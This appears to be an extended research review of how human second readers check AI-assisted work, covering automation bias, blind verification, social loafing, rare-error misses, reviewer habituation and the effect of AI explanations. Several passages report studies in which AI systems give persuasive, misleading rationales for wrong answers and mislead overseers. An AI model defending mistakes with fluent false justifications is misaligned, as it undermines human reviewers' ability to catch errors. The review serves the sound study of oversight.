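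Spanish examiners objected before the arrest, in a negative report on 13 April. The FBI laboratory did not re-examine the print, and the inspector general lists that failure among the main causes of the error. The disagreement should have led to arbitration, but the laboratory trusted its own examiners too much to reopen the case.

### Lists, scores and other people's conclusions

A computer's ranking can influence an examiner before any colleague sees the case. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal work, and varied where the matching print appeared. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly rejected it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to choose a wrong print from the top of the list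 than from lower down, even when the matching print was further down the same list.

One experiment suggests that seeing an earlier answer can affect what a reader notices without changing the verdict. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a robber with three similar-looking faces. They randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the face with the top score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. Yet when they chose a culprit, they picked the three faces about equally often. The participants were members of the public, and most failed an attention check, so the results are weak evidence about trained examiners.

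In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students the same six comparisons. Some participants saw another examiner's conclusions first, and one group was told these came from an internationally recognised expert. Specialists who saw the conclusions became more reluctant to declare a match. They made four errors, while students who saw them made 46, far more than the larger number of students would explain. So training can protect against a wrong verdict, at least in a short test. But the specialists' caution was a reaction to someone else's conclusion, and too much of it in casework would leave true matches unconfirmed.

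### Blind verification at the FBI

Before the Mayfield error, FBI examiners could choose who verified their work and discuss the case with that person. If the verifier would not confirm the match, a supervisor could find another, and nobody had to record the refusal. The head of the unit had not had to resolve a disagreement since taking the job in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications.

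The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that the laboratory began requiring examiners to record their analysis of the crime-scene print before they saw any known prints. If they noticed another feature during the comparison, they marked it on a second photograph, so a reviewer could tell which features they had found without the known prints.

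Ordinary verifiers were still primed, because they received the first examiner's notes and knew the conclusion. The laboratory added a blind verification for cases in which it had reached a conclusion about only one print, because it thought the risk of error was highest there. A supervisor chose a verifier from a different team, who was less likely to have overheard discussion of the case. The verifier received unmarked photographs instead of images from the search screen, which would have revealed that the computer had proposed the match. In some of these cases, the first examiner had excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion, so the verifier could not assume that a match was expected.

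The inspector general had also recommended adding decoy prints that did not match, but the laboratory found realistic ones too difficult and time-consuming to make. The simpler precautions may have been enough to hide the verdict, since examiners said they could not guess it from the package they received.

All the examiners whom the inspector general interviewed for the 2011 review had been in at least a few disagreements, and they said they felt free to disagree. That is a striking change from a unit whose head had never had to settle a disagreement. But the interviews don't measure how many errors the checks catch, and the laboratory changed its record-keeping and its selection of verifiers at the same time as it introduced blind checks. The laboratory also said it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004, but that excludes errors nobody has found.

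Other fingerprint services have tried cheaper methods that hide less information. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a service that removes names from the candidate list and shows the known print only after the examiner has analysed the crime-scene print. The service was also considering removing the computer's scores and shuffling the list, but wanted more research first.

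### The case against blindness

A blind check requires a complete second reading. In the simulated trial by Westbrook's team, independent checks added about five minutes to each set of medications, and nurses overwhelmingly said such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse made nurses less likely to follow the rules. A hospital that requires independent checks without freeing up time for them will probably get primed checks, as the hospital in Sydney did.

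The time spent checking may also do more good elsewhere. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and recorded no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 children over 40 months. An increase in very rare errors could still have gone undetected. But the finding supports ISMP and the FBI, which have each concluded that blind checks should be reserved for the cases that most need them.

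Blind readers also disagree more often than readers who have seen the first verdict, and not always because someone has made a mistake that matters. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners sometimes contradict each other, and even their own earlier decisions, without any biasing information. Showing the second reader the first verdict hides some of this variation. An organisation that introduces blind checks will discover it and have to pay someone to resolve the disagreements.

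Another objection is that blindness withholds information that would make the second reader more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* discusses this objection and answers it with a model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence for a match. This can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka recount, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A confession may well be true, and an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. But the court then receives the confession twice, once from the police and once through its effect on the fingerprint evidence.

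The objection is stronger for information that the reader needs to do the work. To advise the director, the colleague needs to know the question and any later amendments to the contract. But the colleague can give a first answer without seeing the analyst's conclusion, and can change their mind after seeing it, as long as the first answer stays on record. The FBI's two photographs work the same way.

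Some information is both useful and biasing. An examiner who knows that a suspect came from a computer search may trust the computer too much, but also has good reason to demand stronger evidence, because such searches turn up so many near matches. The FBI's blind verifiers don't see the search screen, so they may avoid the bias but also not know to demand stronger evidence. A laboratory could avoid this problem by setting a higher standard for every match that began with a search, whether or not the verifier knows about the search.

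A blind check also can't correct for flaws in the material that both readers share. Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints really were alike, and a blind verifier would have received the same two prints. The same problem arises with the contract if the analyst chooses what the colleague sees. If the analyst tries to keep the check blind by sending only clause 14 and the director's question, the colleague may well notice the proviso about the second anniversary but can't find the automatic renewal, which is in clause 22.

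## Workload, rare errors and shared responsibility

Even if the colleague receives the whole contract and writes down an answer before seeing the memo, the check can fail because they don't look hard enough. They may assume that the company's lawyer will catch anything serious, or they may have read a hundred sound memos in a row. They may also know from experience that every objection takes up an afternoon.

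### Crews in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether a second person protects against automation bias, in experiments that Skitka describes in the NASA report. Students flew a simple simulator on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the map and gauges were always right.

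In one experiment, students worked alone, half with the aid and half without it. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

The next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two. This time the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew the pilot worked the controls, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The crews did no better than the solo students on either kind of error. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of the events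 independently, the pair would miss only about 10%.

The researchers also varied the training:

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a clear difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not help, and no training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not announce them. Trained students can question each instruction the aid gives, but when it gives none, they have nothing in particular to question. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same pattern.

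These crews were not independent second readers, though. The two students watched the same screen, one of them made every response, and the other had sums to do. The experiment shows that a second person who is present but partly busy may add nothing. It does not show why, because the researchers recorded what each crew did but not how closely each member watched.

### Less effort from each person

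In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey directly measured how people checked an automated system. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which the system made 144 reports in about 48 minutes, each on the state of a reaction chamber. Participants could verify each report by opening two readings, but they also had two other tasks to do. Some worked alone, while others learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same reports and that only the team's joint result would count.

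| Who checked | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Either member of a pair | 125 |

Pairs covered 125 checks, not significantly more than the 112 covered by people working alone. If each partner had checked independently and as often as the solo participants, a pair would have covered about 137. The second person therefore added only 13 checks out of a possible 25 or so. People with partners also checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

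This looks like the social loafing that Westbrook suspected among nurses. With so few participants, the real benefit of a partner could be larger or smaller than 13 checks. The automation also never failed in this experiment, so nobody had an error to catch.

In Cymek (2018), *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as solo participants, and the pair did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expected feedback reduced the loss. An office that records only that two people approved a memo, and not who checked which clauses, is closer to the condition without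 expected feedback, where the second person added nothing.

People don't always try less hard when they share a task with someone else. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who examine scans of metal parts for flaws. Fifty-five participants, most of them trainees in the field, checked what they thought was another inspector's report on 37 flaws. Bertović had put 13 errors into it: three missing flaws, eight wrong sizes and two flaws that did not exist. Some participants read that the inspector had many years' experience, and Bertović expected them to try less hard, but they did not. Participants in both groups found flaws that were missing from the report and removed false ones, although on average the report had as many wrong sizes after their check as before it.

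Bertović suggests that they were compensating for a weak partner. That is plausible, since they rated the inspector's work below their own, but nobody did the task alone for comparison, so they may have worked normally. Bertović also describes a more direct test by Marold, in which participants put in more effort when they heard that their partner might be slacking. In contrast, Bertović reports that in an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, people checking transcripts made more errors when they believed that they shared the job with a reliable partner or computer.

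How carefully people check work seems to depend on how good they think the other checker is. This is a problem for second readers of AI-assisted work, because a careful first user with a good AI system will usually hand over sound work. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first was making almost no mistakes, they checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining errors.

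There is less evidence that the first user slackens. Bertović had 29 people inspect scans twice, once believing that someone else would repeat the inspection. They found as many flaws either way. Newer nurses in the trial by Westbrook's team, however, caught fewer errors when they were the first of two checkers. The tasks may explain the difference, but both groups were small.

### Readers miss more when errors are rare

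Even a reader who feels wholly responsible will probably miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner on each image when tools were rare.

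Some of this is sensible. Let *p* be the share of items that are wrong, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed error. A reader who wants to keep the total cost down should flag an item only if the evidence in it is at least

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × *F* ÷ *M*

times as likely to appear in a wrong item as in a sound one. Suppose a missed error costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If one item in ten is wrong, the threshold is 0.45, and the reader should flag an item even when the evidence leans slightly towards its being sound. If one in 100 is wrong, the threshold is about 5, and a mild doubt is no longer enough.

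The effect on the catch rate can be large. In the standard statistical model, the reader's suspicion of an item follows one bell curve for sound items and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, a reader who follows the rule misses 8% of the errors when one item in ten is wrong, and 42% when one in 100 is. The model assumes that the reader never gets bored or tired. To keep the reader's threshold at 0.45 at the lower error rate, a missed error would have to be 220 times as bad as a false alarm.

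Better AI output therefore makes each remaining error harder to catch, even if the errors themselves are no subtler. The volunteers' miss rates show what this might mean for 1,000 pieces of work:

| Wrong items in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Items read for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 143 |

The better AI is still clearly preferable, because three errors go uncaught instead of 16. But when the number of errors falls to a tenth, the number that go uncaught falls only to about a fifth, and the second reader has to read twelve times as much for each error caught. The volunteers were searching pictures, so the exact figures won't apply to memos or code.

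The main experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* comes closer to the second reader's situation. Forty-two students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone and had 96 defects to find. Others received the boards after a robot had supposedly inspected them and marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

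Each student used the mouse to move a small clear window over blurred images, so the researchers could see where everyone had looked and for how long. The two groups uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time on it, and students who followed the robot said they had tried just as hard. They had evidently looked at or very near the defects they missed without noticing them. A manager who timed the second reader, or checked that they had opened every page, would have noticed nothing wrong.

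This experiment can't separate rarity from the other causes. Students in the robot group had encountered no unmarked defects for three quarters of the session, but they were also sharing the job with a robot that had been reliable so far. Second readers of good AI-assisted work will usually face both conditions at once.

### Habit among code reviewers

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, but second readers may do the job for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI coding agents for public software projects. The researchers compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

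| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

About half of the reviewers became more approving and just over a quarter became less so. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June while approval of the agents' changes rose, so the reviewers were not simply growing more lenient about everything.

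Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got used to approving, but they admit that the agents' code may have improved, and they did not measure its quality directly. Approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which counts against a general improvement in the code. But a reviewer's count also rises over time, so the two are hard to separate. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a change has less to comment on.

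*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), makes habit look even less certain as an explanation. It confirmed the gradual rise in approvals but found no decline in the comments on four measures, including how much technical detail they contained and whether they asked for something specific. Late comments were also as long as early ones, at about 17 words. The comments reviewers wrote when they objected therefore showed no sign of reduced attention.

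Workload may also have contributed. The median time between a change's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 hours in a person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. Most of that time was probably waiting, since reading one change rarely takes that long. A reviewer with a growing backlog has a reason to approve whatever looks fine, because a change they object to comes back for another review instead of leaving the backlog.

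### When objecting takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting an AI's answer takes more work than approving it. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. The researchers scored seven tables per person, four of which had wrong figures.

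Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took. The extra typing made workers more reluctant to object, whether or not the figure was wrong. That is still a problem for an organisation that cares far more about missed errors than about false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest having someone else make the corrections, so that the person who judges the work has no reason to avoid finding fault.

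They also offered some workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for being among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and most workers could expect not to get it, but some errors may also have been too hard for a bonus to help. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped or invented number, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules explained at the bottom of the screen.

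Early experience with the AI didn't matter much either. Workers who began with three correct figures did about as well afterwards as those who began with three wrong ones. Three examples are hardly enough to form a habit, so this is compatible with the gradual change among code reviewers. Workers' existing opinions had more influence. In the abstract of its *Harvard Data Science Review* version, *Bias in the Loop* names attitude towards AI as the strongest predictor of performance, with sceptics catching more of the AI's errors. Companies that let their keenest AI users volunteer as second readers may therefore get the least suitable people.

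### A thousand memos, ten of them wrong

If a second reader handles 1,000 AI-assisted memos a month and ten contain a serious error, the reader will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than most experiments suggest, because researchers usually include many errors so that they have enough to measure. In the emissions study, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. About a third of the report that Bertović's participants checked was wrong, and 40 of the 60 mammograms that Taib's radiologists read contained cancers.

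Most of the reader's objections will also be mistaken. If they catch seven of the ten errors and wrongly flag 2% of the sound memos, they will raise about 20 false alarms for seven real errors. First users will learn that about three in four objections are mistaken, and may start to dispute all of them. If the reader also has to write up each objection and propose a correction, approving a doubtful memo becomes easier than objecting to it.

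Rewarding the reader for accuracy would do more harm than good here, because someone who approved every memo unread would be right 99% of the time. Hiring another reader to share the load could also help less than expected, unless each reader expects someone to check their individual results.

The company would have trouble noticing a decline in the reader's catch rate. If the rate halved, the number of flagged memos would fall from about 27 a month to about 23, which could easily happen by chance. A steady rise in approvals would look the same whether the AI was improving or the reader had stopped paying attention. The company could tell the difference only if it knew about some of the errors in advance, for instance because it had planted them.

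## How AI-written justifications affect the reader

In the contract case, the analyst's memo left out the AI system's explanation that the second anniversary only fixes the date of the first price review. The analyst could have attached the explanation to help the colleague judge the memo. But it had convinced the analyst, who had clause 14 open at the time, so it might well have convinced the colleague too.

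The analyst could send the colleague any of four things:

- a bare verdict, that the company can leave at any time on 90 days' notice
- the same verdict with the system's reasons
- the clauses that the system found relevant, with page numbers but no verdict
- two opposing arguments, one for leaving at any time and one for having to wait two years

### Four kinds of help compared

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested all four on one task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online workers judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and reached a verdict. The researchers divided the workers into ten groups of about 72 and showed each group a different part of this output, or none.

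The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It got 60.5% of these right, a lower score than people working alone. In the table, "better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from workers who saw no AI output.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
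| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, quotations and reasoning | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Search results and quotations, no verdict | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The full reasoning helped most when the AI was right but was among the most harmful kinds of help when it was wrong, so it did not clearly improve accuracy overall. The quotations without a verdict were the only help that made workers more accurate when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that a fact-checker can find the right web pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

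The verdict alone came close to doing significant harm, so the experiment doesn't show that bare verdicts are safe. Radiologists in Dratsch's study followed many wrong verdicts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar effect for nine readers of brain scans, but only among the less experienced. Of the scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% clear without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% clear both times.

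By a later round, practice had made Jain's workers much better at fact-checking, and the quotations no longer helped them. The full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate overall. Because the 280 sentences were hard for the AI, we can learn little from these results about mistakes that an AI system makes with high confidence. But they suggest that an expert second reader may gain nothing from reading the AI's material and may become less accurate.

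### Reasons for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, measured how much a misleading reason adds to a wrong verdict. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the participants rated news headlines, with these results:

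| Change in belief, on the five-point scale | False headline that the AI called true | True headline that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a misleading reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The reasons made the damage more than 40% worse. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. Those who said they knew the topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a misleading reason for it. (The other participants rated trivia, but those results are harder to trust, because the paper lists as true the statement that a plane's black box is black. Flight recorders are orange.)

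When the facts in a reason did not support the verdict, people believed false headlines less, by about a third of a point, but there was no clear effect on true headlines. A reader can test an argument's logic without looking anything up, but not its facts. The system's explanation of clause 14 is logical, because an anniversary that only fixed the date of a price review would not stop the company from leaving. But the premise is wrong, and the colleague can discover that only by reading the contract.

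The researchers chose the best of GPT-3's explanations, so its typical output would probably have been less persuasive. Newer models write far better, and they can defend a mistake even when no one has asked them to deceive. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), an AI agent reviewed a simpler program's decisions. The agent was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the program alone, and it gave a coherent rationale each time it replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

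A second reader usually has to find the fault in a finished argument. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people that task. Each person read one chain of AI reasoning about a moral question, along with the picture and text it was based on, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted three kinds of error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
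|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| With a necessary fact or step left out | 39.4% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |

Most readers missed the omissions even though the question had alerted them to possible errors. Some of the 39% were probably guessing, since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models. In the contract case, the missing renewal in clause 22 is an omission of this kind.

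Confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40% compared with neutral wording. It did not change how much readers said they trusted the AI or agreed with it. Asking second readers whether they trust the system is therefore a poor test of how carefully they read. However, the readers were considering moral questions, which offer less to check against than a contract does. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent AI text encourages automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

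### When checking is worth the trouble

Explanations might do so little to stop people accepting wrong answers because people have no good reason to check them. Jain and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and others, describe over-reliance as often being a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. Let *q* be the chance, as the reader sees it, that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

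*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 5% chance that the memo is wrong, that reading the whole contract would reveal 80% of mistakes, and that missing one would do as much harm as losing 20 hours of work. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 hours, or 48 minutes. If reading the contract takes an hour and a half, the colleague will reasonably trust the memo.

An explanation can change this calculation in two ways. If it only sounds convincing, the colleague may lower their estimate of the chance of a mistake from 5% to 1%. The full check is then worth only about ten minutes but takes as long as before. If the explanation quotes clause 14 and gives the page, the colleague can look it up in three minutes. Even if this finds only half as many mistakes as reading the whole contract, it is worth 24 minutes at the original 5% and nearly five minutes at 1%.

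On this account, an explanation protects the reader only when it makes checking easier than trusting. A quotation with a page number does this because the reader can compare it with the source. A fluent description of how such contracts usually work gives the reader nothing to compare, so they can only believe it or start from scratch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the related point that people may rely on a model without proper verification when a task demands more than they can process. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They also cite an earlier review in which undue trust was more likely when automation was harder to verify.

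The theory is probably incomplete. Confident wording made Park's readers less likely to report errors, although it did not make checking harder and they did not say they trusted the AI more. The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. The company would pay for the extra years of software, but the colleague would have to spend an afternoon checking the memo, which makes trusting it even more attractive.

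People seem more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed an AI system's links to outside sources. In their own fact-checking experiment, they put two short documents one click away on the same screen, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both for every claim.

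Each participant saw eight claims with AI verdicts, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or ask for more research. One group got reasons for the verdicts, another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third group got none.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
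| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they led people to open less of the evidence. People who trusted the AI more relied less on the evidence and more on the explanations. This may be an efficient shortcut for someone working alone, but a second reader who takes it learns about the source mostly from the AI system and becomes less independent, even if just as accurate on average.

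### When reasons help

Reasons can also help readers accept good advice they would otherwise reject. Some arbitration panels in breast screening, for example, have rejected correct AI flags. Readers can find faults in the explanation itself, too. One of Warren's participants wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found both benefits in one experiment. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Three of the groups saw more than these answers.

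| What participants saw | Chose the right answer when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and AI-written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| The answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI-written reasons raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. This is the best evidence for sending the reasons with the answer. But readers still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Nobody in this experiment worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether readers would have caught more of those mistakes on their own.

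The same researchers got a different result with puzzles that asked people to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone (37% correct), again after seeing the AI's answer (50%), and again after seeing an explanation (49%). Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. In a second experiment, with 20 people per group, those who received written reasons corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models.

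A likely explanation is that the two tasks take different amounts of effort to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the argument with the text. To check a written description of a visual pattern, a reader has to match words to shapes and more or less solve the puzzle again. Checking Clause 14 is similar to checking an LSAT answer, as long as the colleague has the contract.

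Explanations don't have to be in words. In a study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with the advice and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the BI-RADS scale. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results:

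| Order of reading | Wrong advice followed, without heatmaps | Wrong advice followed, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Radiologist's own reading first | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The article's title refers to the AI's advice. The explanations had the opposite effect, reducing the influence of wrong advice by about half. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, so they can judge the tissue directly. If the highlighted area looks harmless, the advice becomes much less persuasive.

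The heatmaps may account for only part of the improvement, however, because they always came in the third round, when the radiologists had already seen the images twice and had some practice with the AI. The odds of following wrong advice fell by about 40% after statistical adjustment, while the raw counts imply a fall of about 60%. The study had only six readers at one hospital, so the result needs repeating, with the heatmaps appearing in a randomly chosen round. Surprisingly, making their own reading first gave these radiologists little protection. In about a third of the cases with wrong advice, they changed a correct first reading to match the advice.

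Reviewing court files is closer to the contract case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a system that checks debt-collection cases in which the defendant has not responded. The system extracts quotations from the file, confirms that each one appears there, and then writes a recommendation with links to the pages. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the system, allowing ten minutes for each case.

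Students using the system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the legal requirements and spent 26% less time on each. Accuracy on the date of the last payment, which can decide whether the claim is too old, rose from 78% to 88%. Most of the largest time savings were on requirements where students had to search several pages for a particular fact. Students using the system caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided.

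All the students who used the system received the citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the AI's advice. It also included few defective cases of each type. When the amount requested did not match the original complaint, students with the system rejected 17 of 18 defective cases, while students without it rejected 11. When there was a gap in the proof of who owned the debt, each group caught only three of six.

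A genuine quotation can also mislead. If the system quoted the words about 90 days' notice but stopped before the proviso, the quotation would pass the test, and the colleague would discover the problem only by reading the rest of clause 14. A link to the page is therefore safer than a quotation alone, though neither helps with a clause the system overlooked.

### Arguments for both answers

AI researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to judge systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides. The researchers hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent can point out flaws.

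Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version with 192 people who lacked specialist knowledge in *Confirmation bias*. The participants answered hard two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, and then everyone could question the model freely. The opposing arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

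In a second experiment, people read long answers from the model and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Access to outside evidence is not enough if the reader begins with the AI's answer and looks for reasons to accept it.

A one-sided argument can be worse, especially from a capable system. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others in which a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were right less often. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a good AI system gives a wrong answer in normal use. But when such a system does make a mistake, the quality of its writing makes the reader more likely to accept it.

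The debate version in the DeepMind experiment neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored it. It was significantly less useful than the quotations alone. Opposing arguments therefore seem to reduce over-reliance partly by making people less willing to accept AI answers, whether right or wrong.

That trade-off might suit a second reader whose main job is to catch mistakes, but it would work badly when mistakes are rare, because nearly every memo would come with a polished argument against a correct answer. An organisation could reduce this problem by asking for opposing arguments only on answers that are uncertain or could do serious harm.

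### Reasons that come from a colleague

Almost all of this evidence concerns one person working with an AI system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them used novices. Interventions such as explanations improved people's reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

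The second reader of the contract memo is in a different position, because the AI's reasons come from a trusted colleague who has already accepted them. A search of recent preprints found no experiment on this situation, but it was too limited to rule one out. Park's participants came closest, since they read finished AI reasoning they had not helped produce. But they knew it came from an AI, and no colleague had endorsed it. Programmers who receive an AI-written review with the code they have to check are in a similar position to the second reader.

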